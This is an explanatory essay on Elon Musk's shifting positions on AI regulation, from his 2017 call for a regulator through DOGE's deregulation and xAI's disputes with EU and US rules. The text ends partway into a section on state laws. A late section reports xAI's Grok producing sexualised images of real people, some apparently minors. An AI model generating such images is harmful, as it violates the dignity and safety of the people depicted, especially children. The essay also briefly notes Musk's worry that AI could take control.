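# Elon Musk on AI regulation, from the 2017 call for a regulator to the deregulation of 2025

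## Musk's case for an AI regulator, 2014 to 2024

Elon Musk runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. In December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT. He left after a struggle over its control and founded a rival, xAI, in 2023. For about ten years he was one of the most prominent businessmen asking governments to regulate artificial intelligence. He asked US governors for regulation in 2017, asked senators and a British prime minister in 2023, and backed a California safety bill in 2024. From late 2024 he led a campaign to cut federal regulation, and he and his companies have since opposed particular AI rules in Europe and the United States. How far the two positions conflict depends on what he originally asked for, which was much vaguer than his warnings about AI.

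Musk's warnings concerned existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. At a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". According to CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies such risks, he also said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, so that nobody did anything very foolish. He compared AI developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon. *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people 'like an asteroid'* (Mollman, 2023) reports his claim, made years after the event, that he spent his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama urging AI regulation.

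### The speech to the governors

Musk first argued at length for an AI regulator on 15 July 2017, at the summer meeting of the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. More than thirty governors attended, according to Inverse. Most of the hour was about cars, solar panels and rockets. AI came up because the host, Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada, asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. In his answer, Musk began arguing for regulation almost at once, according to the transcript from The Singju Post.

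In Musk's account, governments usually set up a safety agency only many years after bad things happen and the public protests, and companies resist because they dislike being told what to do. He accepted this for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, because accidents there harmed some people but not society as a whole. AI, he thought, was a "rare case" in which government had to act first, because it threatened civilisation itself and a society harmed in that way may get no chance to regulate afterwards.

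Musk's case for regulating AI before a disaster holds only if the first serious accident could be irreversible, and in 2017 he did little to show that it could. His example was an AI program told to maximise the value of a share portfolio. It buys defence stocks, bets against consumer stocks and starts a war by hacking an airline's routing system, sending a passenger jet over a combat zone and tipping off the forces below that an enemy plane is overhead. Such a war would be terrible, but governments have come through wars before and made rules afterwards. Musk explained why an AI disaster might be different in April 2023, when he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that "the AI may be in control at that point", as National Review reported. In that case, rules would come too late because people could no longer impose them. The contested part of his case is the claim that AI systems could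 take control in this way, since the rest is fairly ordinary precaution.

His other argument that day does not depend on AI causing an irreversible catastrophe. He told the governors that companies have to race because a firm that holds back while its competitor builds AI will lose, and its shareholders will want to know why it is so slow. A regulator can tell all of them to pause, check that the work is safe, and then let them continue. This is a standard collective-action argument, also used to support pollution limits, and it is probably the stronger of the two. Its weakness is that an American agency can hold back only the companies under American law.

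Musk had experience with regulators. The Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency oversee Tesla, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees SpaceX. He found this oversight irksome, but he doubted that even a committed libertarian would abolish the FAA and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners in a bad quarter.

### Objections, and a request about car dealers

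Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, raised the best objection of the session. He asked why policymakers should write rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. If people heard about a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, he said, they would want to ban it, and then nobody would have natural gas. He also asked what policymakers were supposed to require, beyond telling companies to slow down. Musk replied that the government lacked even "insight" into AI, so it should set up an agency whose first job was to find out what was going on, and then make rules for public safety. This addressed Ducey's concern about regulating without enough knowledge, but not his question about what the rules should require.

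Musk expected AI companies ("most of them, not mine") to complain that regulation would stifle innovation and push the work to China. He countered that neither Boeing nor the carmakers had moved there. That is a fair answer to the fear that American firms will leave, but it doesn't address the fear that Chinese firms, with no such regulator, will pull ahead.

Criticism from outside the meeting was blunter. Higgins reported in *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* that some supporters of AI considered the alarm premature given the state of the technology. Musk's evidence of rapid progress had been AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human players at the board game Go, a feat some people had thought twenty years off. Later that month, a viewer of a live broadcast asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, about Musk's call for early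 regulation. Zuckerberg called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" negative and "pretty irresponsible", and according to TechCentral he added that nobody should be asking for a slowdown. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, also quoted Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, who complained that he and many colleagues had tried without success to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers.

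Musk was still wary of regulation in general. Earlier in the same session he had warned the governors that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody goes and kills them. He told them about early motoring laws that required a person with a lantern to walk a hundred paces ahead of the car, and he advised them to scrub their rule books from time to time. SBS News' *Elon Musk talks cars, and humanity's fate* reports that he also asked some governors to lift state franchise laws that stop Tesla from selling its cars directly to customers. He didn't mention this in his public remarks, but representatives of two Democrats confirmed to reporters that it had come up in private meetings, according to SBS News. He therefore called for an AI regulator and asked for deregulation that would help his own company on the same visit. In March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, he said he was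 "not normally an advocate of regulation and oversight" but that AI was a serious danger to the public, MedCity News reported.

### Insight before oversight

Over the following years Musk developed the procedure far more than the rules. On a Tesla earnings call in August 2017 he said that any risk to the public deserves "at least insight from the government", that insight differs from oversight, and that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, read this as an attempt to soften his position, which seems right. In July he had described regulators who could stop every company from proceeding until they were convinced it was safe, but in August he described their first duty as observing.

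The two statements are consistent if they describe stages of one process, and Musk came to present them that way. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018) recounts that at the 2018 festival he asked for a public body with "insight and then oversight". In the Carlson interview he said a group should study AI, then ask the industry for its opinion, then propose rules (Duffy and Maruf, *Elon Musk warns AI could cause 'civilization destruction'*). The fuller wording in Western Standard includes his expectation that the major companies would gradually accept the rules. In September 2023 he added that industry would object to the proposals, the parties would reach some sort of consensus, and the result would become law or regulation. He expected that the United States would at some point have a free-standing AI agency like the FAA or the Federal Communications Commission, both of which enforce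 the rules they make.

Musk's proposed process is close to how American agencies already work, and it gives the companies a say both before and after the draft. But it could easily take years, and Musk offered no interim measure, even though he believed that rules made after the first disaster would be too late.

Musk's proposal left large gaps. He did not say whether a company would need a licence to train or release a model, although a regulator that decides when companies may proceed is doing something very similar to licensing. He also did not give a threshold of cost, computing power or ability above which the rules would apply, or name a penalty for breaking them.

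### 2023: the pause letter, the Senate and Bletchley Park

The most detailed proposals Musk endorsed in this period were in an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). He signed it in March 2023, along with Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and, in the first days, more than 1,100 others (Fortune, 2023). *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest frontier model, a term for one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It also called for lasting measures: regulatory authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, and liability for harm caused by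 AI. Musk incorporated X.AI in the same month, timing that bears on his motives.

On 13 September 2023 Musk joined more than twenty executives, researchers and campaigners at a closed forum in the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, asked who thought government should have a role in overseeing AI, and by Schumer's account every hand went up. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), in *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, found little agreement on anything more specific. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted an authority that would audit certain systems before granting them a licence, while IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, spoke against licensing. Musk did not address that dispute in his remarks to reporters afterwards. He told them that AI needed "a referee", as sports do, to make sure that the players obey the rules and play fairly. He thought Congress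 was "not yet" ready for the role, according to Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'*, and he put the chance that AI "will kill us all" at low but above zero.

Inside the room, Musk had been more specific about which AI deserved attention. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) cites a participant who heard him tell senators not to worry about self-driving cars and to concentrate on "deeper AI", running in data centres big enough to see from space. That scope suited Tesla, which was developing self-driving cars, but gave no such advantage to xAI, which was setting out to build the kind of system he described.

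Others, both at the forum and outside it, doubted the framing altogether. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher on algorithmic bias and the only academic invited, said she had tried to steer the discussion towards existing harms. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit, estimated the combined wealth in the room at $550 billion and could not see how such a gathering would represent the public.

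Seven weeks later Musk attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government had limited the agenda to models at the research frontier, as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* explains. By then he was proposing a more modest referee, which would observe what the leading companies were doing and "at least sound the alarm", he told reporters, including James of Reuters. He said that he did not know what fair rules would be. In 2017 he had feared that governments would act too late. Now he was also worried that they might "jump the gun" and legislate without proper knowledge, according to Villegas (2023), in *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'*.

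The next day he spoke publicly with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?* reproduces the conversation in full. Sunak described an agreement that governments should ideally test models before companies release them. Musk agreed that government had a role wherever public safety was at stake, which he thought included digital superintelligence but not most software. He granted that regulation would be annoying, but said he disagreed with probably less than one percent of the rules his companies faced. When Sunak asked whether governments could build up expertise fast enough, Musk answered that even without firm rules or enforcement power, insight and the ability to warn the public would be "very powerful". Sunak said he hoped they could do better than that. He was asking for more regulation than Musk, who had campaigned for it. A body that can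 only warn is much weaker than the one Musk had described to the governors, which could make every company wait.

He also addressed competition from China, which his Boeing answer had missed. He told Sunak that this was the biggest single objection he heard to any AI regulation, and replied that China was willing to take part. He had discussed AI safety with its leaders that year, and China had now signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned of possible "catastrophic" harm. But the declaration was not binding, and Musk conceded that the effort would be "pointless" without China, which, taken at his word, made the case for an American regulator depend on what Beijing did.

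### SB 1047

In August 2024 Musk endorsed SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It applied to developers who spent more than $100 million on building a model, and Quartz also mentions a threshold of computing power. Those developers would have had to test their models for safety, write safety protocols, keep the ability to shut a model down, protect it from hackers, report security incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights. The state attorney general could have taken civil action against a developer whose model caused "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*.

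The bill included the thresholds and penalties that Musk's own proposals had lacked. It partly followed his 2017 argument for regulating before a disaster, since its safety duties applied beforehand, while the attorney general's action over critical harm came afterward.

OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. So did the investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who endorsed the argument that it would kill open-source AI and slow innovation. Opponents in Congress included the California Democrats Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren (Intelligize, *Consensus Yet to Form on California's Approach to AI Regulation*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, supported the bill, and the AI company Anthropic gave it cautious approval. Wiener agreed with critics who said the federal government should regulate AI, but he pointed to Congress's poor record on technology and saw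 no sign of change (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*).

Musk endorsed Wiener's California AI bill on 26 August 2024. He wrote on X that it was "a tough call" and would upset some people, but that California "should probably pass" the bill, because government regulates any product or technology that is a potential risk to the public. In another post he said that this was consistent with what he had been saying for 20 years, and that most of the xAI team worked in Palo Alto, "so this affects us too". He had made his earliest well-known call for oversight at MIT ten years earlier, though he may have argued for it privately before then. Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) reports that he called support for Wiener's bill a "bitter pill". The two men were political opponents and had already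 clashed over a state law on what schools tell parents about a child's gender identity. Most of Musk's large competitors opposed the bill, and it would probably have burdened his own company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

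## Musk's case for cutting regulation, and what DOGE did to AI oversight

On 12 November 2024, less than three months after Musk endorsed SB 1047, President-elect Donald Trump chose him and Vivek Ramaswamy, a businessman who had sought the Republican presidential nomination, to lead a new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). The next day Musk wrote on X that "we finally have a mandate to delete the mountain of choking regulations" (O'Brien and Krisher, 2024, *Elon Musk's own businesses sit front and center*).

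Musk and Ramaswamy first expected to advise from outside government as volunteers. Instead, on 20 January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that renamed the US Digital Service, an existing technology office, the US DOGE Service. Despite its name, DOGE was not a government department, since only Congress can create one. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025), also set up a temporary organisation within the service, due to close on 4 July 2026, and required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people. It assigned DOGE to modernise federal software and did not mention repealing rules. Ramaswamy left the same day, according to Ballotpedia's *Department of Government Efficiency*. *Signs Of A Renewed Regulatory Reform Push From DOGE*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute,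 a free-market think tank, describes DOGE as targeting budgets and staff first and turning back to regulation only after further orders from Trump.

It is unclear how much authority Musk himself had. In *Declaration of Joshua Fisher* (2025), a sworn statement, the director of the White House Office of Administration described him as a senior adviser to the president who had no formal power to make government decisions and was neither DOGE's administrator nor its employee. He was a "special government employee", a category for people who work for the government for at most 130 days a year. The White House made the declaration in a lawsuit that New Mexico and other states brought against Musk, so it had a reason to describe his powers narrowly. HuffPost's *Trump Ally Elon Musk Is Not Actually In Charge Of DOGE* pointed out that Trump had said Musk led it. Musk announced his departure on 28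 May 2025.

### The case against the rule book

Musk and Ramaswamy (2024) set out the argument in *The DOGE Plan to Reform Government*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 20 November. They wrote that most American legal commands are rules written by unelected officials rather than laws passed by Congress, and that these officials regard themselves as safe from dismissal. Voters therefore cannot remove the people who make most of the rules. They called the bureaucracy an "existential threat" to the republic, a phrase Musk had earlier used about AI.

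Musk's other argument was that regulations accumulate. He had made it briefly to the governors in 2017, and in February 2025 he compared America to Gulliver, tied down by millions of little strings. No single regulation was the "show stopper", he said. This is the strongest part of his case. If each rule does a little good and gets in the way only slightly, officials who review rules one at a time will keep nearly all of them and never consider the burden of obeying them all at once. Somebody who believes this has good reason to reverse the burden of proof and make officials justify keeping a rule.

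The legal plan relied on two Supreme Court rulings. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the court held that an agency needs specific authorisation from Congress to regulate on major economic or policy questions. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it held that federal courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of the law. DOGE would work with lawyers inside the agencies to list the rules that failed these tests, and Trump would pause enforcement of those rules and begin repealing them. Staff cuts would follow, at least in proportion to the rules removed.

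Responding in the Yale Journal on Regulation, one writer agreed that government had become rigid and slow, but thought Musk and Ramaswamy were wrong to blame the number of civil servants and paid too little attention to the legal procedures that would frustrate their own reforms. The writer also found it strange that they relied on the two rulings, which govern how courts judge challenged rules but don't repeal any. *Loper Bright* can hinder deregulation, because an agency that repeals a rule must also defend its reading of the law without deference from the courts. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favoured the project, warned that repealing one rule can take more than a year, and that the rule stays binding in the meantime even if nobody enforces it.

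### "Default gone"

Early on 3 February 2025, Musk held an audio conversation on X with Ramaswamy and two Republican senators, Joni Ernst and Mike Lee, as Lubin reported in The Independent. Trump had just ordered agencies to scrap ten rules for every new one, but Musk expected officials to "game" that order and wanted to go further. He said regulations should be "default gone", and if cutting one proved a mistake, the government could "always add it back in", according to The Washington Times (2025).

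In 2017 Musk had argued that waiting for AI to cause harm before regulating it would be too late. Deleting a rule and restoring it later makes sense only if the country can recover from the harm the rule prevented and the government can restore the rule. By Musk's own account, the country might not recover from harm caused by AI. In February he presented deletion as easily reversible, but his November Wall Street Journal article casts doubt on that. In it he presented deletion as permanent, promising that once Trump had fully rescinded the rules, a future president "couldn't simply flip the switch and revive them" and would have to ask Congress.

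Treating AI as an exception, as Musk had already done in his speech to the governors, resolves the clash over harm. A person can consistently want to repeal most rules and add one new regulator. The exception fits less well with his complaint about unelected officials, because the FAA-style agency he had expected for AI would have unelected staff writing binding rules. Congress could satisfy the Supreme Court by giving the agency clear powers, but the agency would still make law in the way that he and Ramaswamy called antidemocratic.

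Musk did not state the exception for AI in the Wall Street Journal article, which never mentions AI regulation, and The Washington Times records none in his remarks on X. Without an exception, removing regulations by default would include AI rules. But the federal government had few binding AI rules to delete in early 2025, and DOGE affected AI oversight mainly through staffing.

### Biden's order and the AI Safety Institute

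Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as soon as he returned to office. In that order, Biden had asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory within the Commerce Department, to set safety standards for developing and using AI, according to GZERO Media's *Trump plans firings at NIST, tasked with overseeing AI*. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, attributes the revocation to Trump and gives Musk no role in it. Republicans had promised the revocation in their July 2024 platform, before DOGE existed, so Musk's involvement isn't needed to explain it.

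The revocation did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside NIST that wrote guidelines for safe AI and evaluated the security of new models. This was close to the "insight" that Musk had asked government to acquire, though in voluntary form. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had signed up to help with the institute's work around early 2024. Meyer noted that Musk's xAI and Tesla had not.

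On 19 February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs and described the institute as "gutted". Meyer put the planned cut at up to 500 of roughly 3,400 staff. Because the institute was new, most of its staff were still on probation, which left it especially exposed. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI.

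The firings turned out to be much smaller. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST on 3 March, 42 of whom had been hired under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Axios (2025) reported that the 73 included no technical staff. Neither outlet identified anyone from the AI Safety Institute among them.

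Musk's part in this is indirect. Meyer described the planned cuts as typical of those made by the administration and Musk's DOGE team, which targeted probationary workers across the government. But the department carried out the NIST dismissals, and a federal court in California had recently ruled that the government's central personnel office could not order agencies to fire people. Neither Nextgov nor Axios traced the choice of those 73 employees to Musk. The wider cuts selected people by how recently they had joined, so the threat to the institute is weak evidence of what Musk thought about AI safety.

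The White House had its own reasons to shrink the institute's role. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). In June, after Musk had left the government, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) credited the change to Trump's direction and described the centre as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing commercial AI. The centre also gained a task that had little to do with safety, arguing against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. The centre could still examine frontier models, but its mission was much friendlier to the companies that made them.

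### Driverless cars

DOGE's cuts reached AI oversight more directly at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars and can press makers to recall them. *Here are all the ways Tesla could benefit* (Kindy and Slodysko, 2025) reports that the agency had six open investigations into Tesla's self-driving technology in February 2025. Musk had accused the agency of holding back self-driving cars through its investigations and recalls.

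NHTSA confirmed on 24 February that it had laid off 4 percent of its staff, or about 30 people if the percentage is based on the 805 it employed in fiscal 2024. Laing (2025), in *U.S. auto safety agency that's probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*, reported the agency's defence that it had kept the positions critical to saving lives and was still considerably larger than four years earlier. Another 27 employees had accepted a resignation offer by 12 March, according to a letter from the Department of Transportation, which oversees NHTSA. The Washington Post put the total loss, including buyouts, at about 10 percent.

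The cuts fell far more heavily on the people who understood driverless cars. The Post found that DOGE had cut three of roughly seven employees in the unit overseeing the cars' safety, Shakil reported for Reuters. Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* quoted one of the dismissed engineers, who said that very few people in the federal government could adequately assess the safety case for Tesla's vehicles, and that this expertise was now "almost nonexistent". Losing these specialists also undermines the promise to add things back in, because a government can reissue a rule faster than it can rebuild a team.

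*Musk's DOGE is laying off workers at the auto safety agency* (Condon, 2025) attributed the job cuts to DOGE, which ties them more closely to Musk than the cuts at NIST. The evidence that he targeted the driverless-car unit is much weaker. The dismissed workers told the Post that they did not believe DOGE had singled them out for that work. The Department of Transportation's leaders could also exempt probationary employees for public safety reasons, and did exempt some, so they share responsibility for which employees the department lost.

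The cuts worked against something Musk himself wanted. On a call with Tesla investors in October 2024, he said that "there should be a federal approval process for autonomous vehicles" and that he would try to establish one through a department of government efficiency. Nearly 30 states had their own rules for self-driving cars, so a single federal process would have suited Tesla. That process would need staff to judge applications, but DOGE removed almost half of the small team best placed to do it.

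### An AI tool for deleting rules

After Musk left, DOGE pursued the mass deletion of rules he had called for. Public Citizen's *WaPo* excerpts a July 2025 Washington Post article describing a "DOGE AI Deregulation Decision Tool". According to slides dated 1 July, the tool would review about 200,000 federal regulations to find those the law no longer required. DOGE expected about 100,000 to qualify and aimed to eliminate them by January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. Agency staff would give some feedback on the software's choices.

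This test resembles "default gone" in practice. It depends on whether a statute requires a rule, not on whether the rule prevents harm. If an agency wrote a useful safety rule under a general power, and no law required it to, the rule would be a candidate for deletion.

The slides described a tool already in use. The Express Tribune's *DOGE deploys AI to target thousands of federal regulations* reported that it had reviewed rules at the housing department and written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and that the White House had not formally endorsed the whole plan. A spokesperson told E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI* only that the administration was exploring "all options". The radio station WJBC reported that engineers who had entered government under Musk's initiative built the tool. It therefore came from the organisation he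 shaped, but the slides date from a month after he left and do not show that he approved this plan. The tool targeted federal rules in general, and the published accounts do not single out any rules on AI.

### Conflicts of interest

Many of these agencies regulated companies that Musk ran or owned. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said in November 2024 that an adviser outside government could avoid the conflict-of-interest laws, but an official would have to sell his businesses, stay out of matters affecting them or get a rare waiver. Musk then became a White House employee, which made him subject to those laws.

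Critics had warned of a conflict of interest over AI before Musk started at DOGE. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's budget-cutter-in-chief role for Trump is a 'dangerous combination'*, cited the investor Reid Hoffman, a critic of Trump, who thought that owning xAI gave Musk a serious conflict in setting AI policy for every American company. Richard Schoenstein, a litigator, feared that Musk could steer contracts to xAI, remove regulatory hurdles for it or push the government to crack down on OpenAI and Anthropic. Goldman acknowledged that Musk's support for SB 1047 complicated this criticism.

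In April 2025, Democratic staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) warned that Musk's position might let him evade oversight and derail investigations. In June, *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, made the longest list of allegations, with more than 100 numbered items. Warren is a Democrat and a determined opponent of the administration, and the document presents only the case against Musk. Its items include the NHTSA layoffs, the government's growing use of xAI's chatbot Grok to analyse federal data, and the Transportation Department's weakening of crash-reporting requirements for self-driving cars. Tesla had reported most of the crashes that led to a series of federal investigations, and Trump's transition team had recommended scrapping the requirements altogether.

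Warren's office conceded that not every item broke the law, but argued that some may have violated the ban on officials taking part in particular matters in which they have a financial interest. Many items show only that an agency had investigated a Musk company and that the administration later cut the agency's staff or dismissed its leaders. Because so many agencies oversaw Musk's companies, almost any government-wide cut would produce that pattern. Proving a violation would require evidence that Musk personally took part in a decision affecting his companies, and there is little public evidence that he did so in the cuts at NIST and NHTSA. Even without it, the NHTSA cuts created an obvious appearance of a conflict of interest.

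Musk's side had replied earlier, in general terms. Before the election he wrote on X that he had never asked Trump "for any favors, nor has he offered me any". In January 2025 a transition spokesman said the White House would ensure that DOGE and the people involved with it followed conflict-of-interest rules. The White House did not respond when Kindy and Slodysko asked in February how it would handle investigations of Tesla and Musk's other companies.

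## AI rules that Musk and his companies have opposed in Europe and the United States

The responses of Musk and his companies to particular laws are better evidence of which AI rules he himself objected to than DOGE's cuts, which affected rules and staff across the whole government. He and his companies often gave reasons for their responses, and those reasons differ a good deal from rule to rule.

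### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. Since 2 August 2025 it has placed duties on companies that release new general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as xAI's Grok. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was to begin enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Every provider must document its models and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Makers of the most advanced models must also manage what the Act calls "systemic risk".

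The Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up, shows companies how to meet these duties. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork than companies that prove compliance by other means.

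On 31 July 2025, three weeks after the Commission published the Code, xAI announced on X that it would sign only the chapter on safety and security. The company said it supported AI safety, but called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach. The statement, quoted in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Shah, 2025), named no harmful requirement apart from copyright. xAI's position fell between those of its competitors. Google had promised to sign the Code, and Microsoft's president thought his company probably would. Meta refused because, it said, the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act.

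The Commission lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories. It mentions xAI separately, and says the company will have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright through "alternative adequate means". By declining those two chapters, xAI gave up an easy way to prove compliance, but it must still meet all of the law's requirements.

xAI accepted the chapter closest to Musk's own warnings. It applies to the few companies with the most advanced models, and Musk had similarly told senators in 2023 to concentrate on "deeper AI". xAI therefore did not reject the AI Act's approach to safety. Musk's case for a regulator also did not commit him to any view on copyright.

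xAI's refusal to sign the transparency chapter is harder to reconcile with that case. The chapter offers companies a standard form for documenting their models, and this documentation would provide a modest form of the "insight" that Musk had wanted governments to have. xAI's stated reason is also awkward for Musk, because he had told the governors to expect the same complaint about stifled innovation from other companies.

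Musk has since made a much broader objection to the European rules than xAI's complaint about copyright. In *Musk kritiserer Europas KI-reguleringer*, published by the Norwegian technology outlet Digi.no on 6 September 2026, Knudsen (2026) reported that Musk thought Europe's AI regulations were greatly delaying development and that he urged people to embrace the technology. Almost any enforceable safety rule delays something, as the regulator that Musk proposed in 2017 would have done. His criticism makes sense if he believes that the European rules cause delay without making anybody safer, but he would need to show that this is true of these particular rules.

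All of this is public campaigning or a company's open decision about a voluntary code. Neither xAI's statement nor Musk's criticism is evidence of lobbying in the narrower sense of private meetings with officials or letters to them.

### The fine on X

The Digital Services Act is a separate law that covers how online platforms handle content, advertising and transparency. It applies to Musk mainly because he owns X. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the act after a two-year investigation. This was the EU's first decision that a platform had failed to comply with the law (AP, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, 2025).

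The Commission found three breaches, none of which concerned AI. X's blue checkmark misled users about which accounts it had verified, its public record of advertisements was not transparent enough, and it did not give researchers proper access to public data. The Commission based the size of the fine on the gravity, duration and impact of the breaches (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The fine is evidence of how Musk regards European regulation of his businesses, but it is little evidence of his views on regulating AI.

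Musk's first public response to the EU's fine on X was "Bullshit", according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. Within hours he called for the EU to be abolished. Gandhi (2025), in *Elon Musk calls for abolishing the EU after the bloc fined X*, quotes his post of 6 December, in which he wanted sovereignty returned to individual countries so that governments could "better represent their people". He and Ramaswamy had made a similar complaint about American agencies. Musk also shut down the Commission's advertising account on X, but this had little effect on the Commission because it had stopped paying for advertisements there two years earlier, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*.

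A more considered response followed in court on 16 February 2026, when X's companies, xAI's holding company and Musk personally each brought a case against the Commission. According to heise online, all three sued because the fine was directed at each of them. X alleged a superficial investigation, serious procedural errors and a "tortured interpretation" of the law, which it thought suggested bias by the prosecutors (quoted by Bitdefender). These arguments concern how the Commission applied the law to X, and a company could make them without objecting to the law itself.

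Five months later X was cooperating, at least in part, and on 15 July the Commission accepted its plan to open up its advertising record and give researchers better access to data. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) called the measures an important step towards letting outsiders monitor the risks that X creates. X has six months to carry them out, and an independent auditor will check the results, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). The Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators that advises the Commission, had judged the plan inadequate overall, according to MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026). The Commission approved it anyway and promised to watch closely.

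### Grok's images

The EU's next case against X did concern AI. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) cites reports of roughly 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, thousands of which appeared to show minors. Tech Policy Press' *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

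The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. Its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), sets out two duties that X may have broken. A very large platform must assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including the spread of illegal content and harm connected with gender-based violence. It must also send the Commission a special risk assessment before introducing a feature that would critically change those risks.

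X had published three annual risk reports by then or soon after, and none of them assessed Grok. According to the commentary in Tech Policy Press, which draws on a forthcoming study of those reports, X could not justify leaving Grok out as a separate product, because Grok was either part of X's service or a related system. X also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" in one of the reports. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in the same commentary.

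X responded to the outcry by adding guardrails to stop Grok from undressing real people. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026, and the Trump administration was pressing Europe to relax its enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The EU has been introducing a ban on "nudification" tools under the AI Act. Tech Policy Press questions whether new provisions are the answer when the Commission could vigorously enforce the existing ones.

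The allegation in this case is that X ignored the rule, so it would be a stretch to say that Musk opposed it. But the rule closely follows what he urged on the governors in 2017, which was that somebody should check the danger before the public is exposed to it. He also told Sunak that government had a role wherever public safety was at stake. Although Musk could reply that he was talking about threats to civilisation, and that image editing isn't one, a tool that produces sexual images of children on request surely is a matter of public safety.

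### State laws and federal pre-release review

In the United States, xAI has gone to court against a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, and against Colorado's AI law. The California law covers a subject similar to that of the transparency chapter that xAI declined to sign in Europe.

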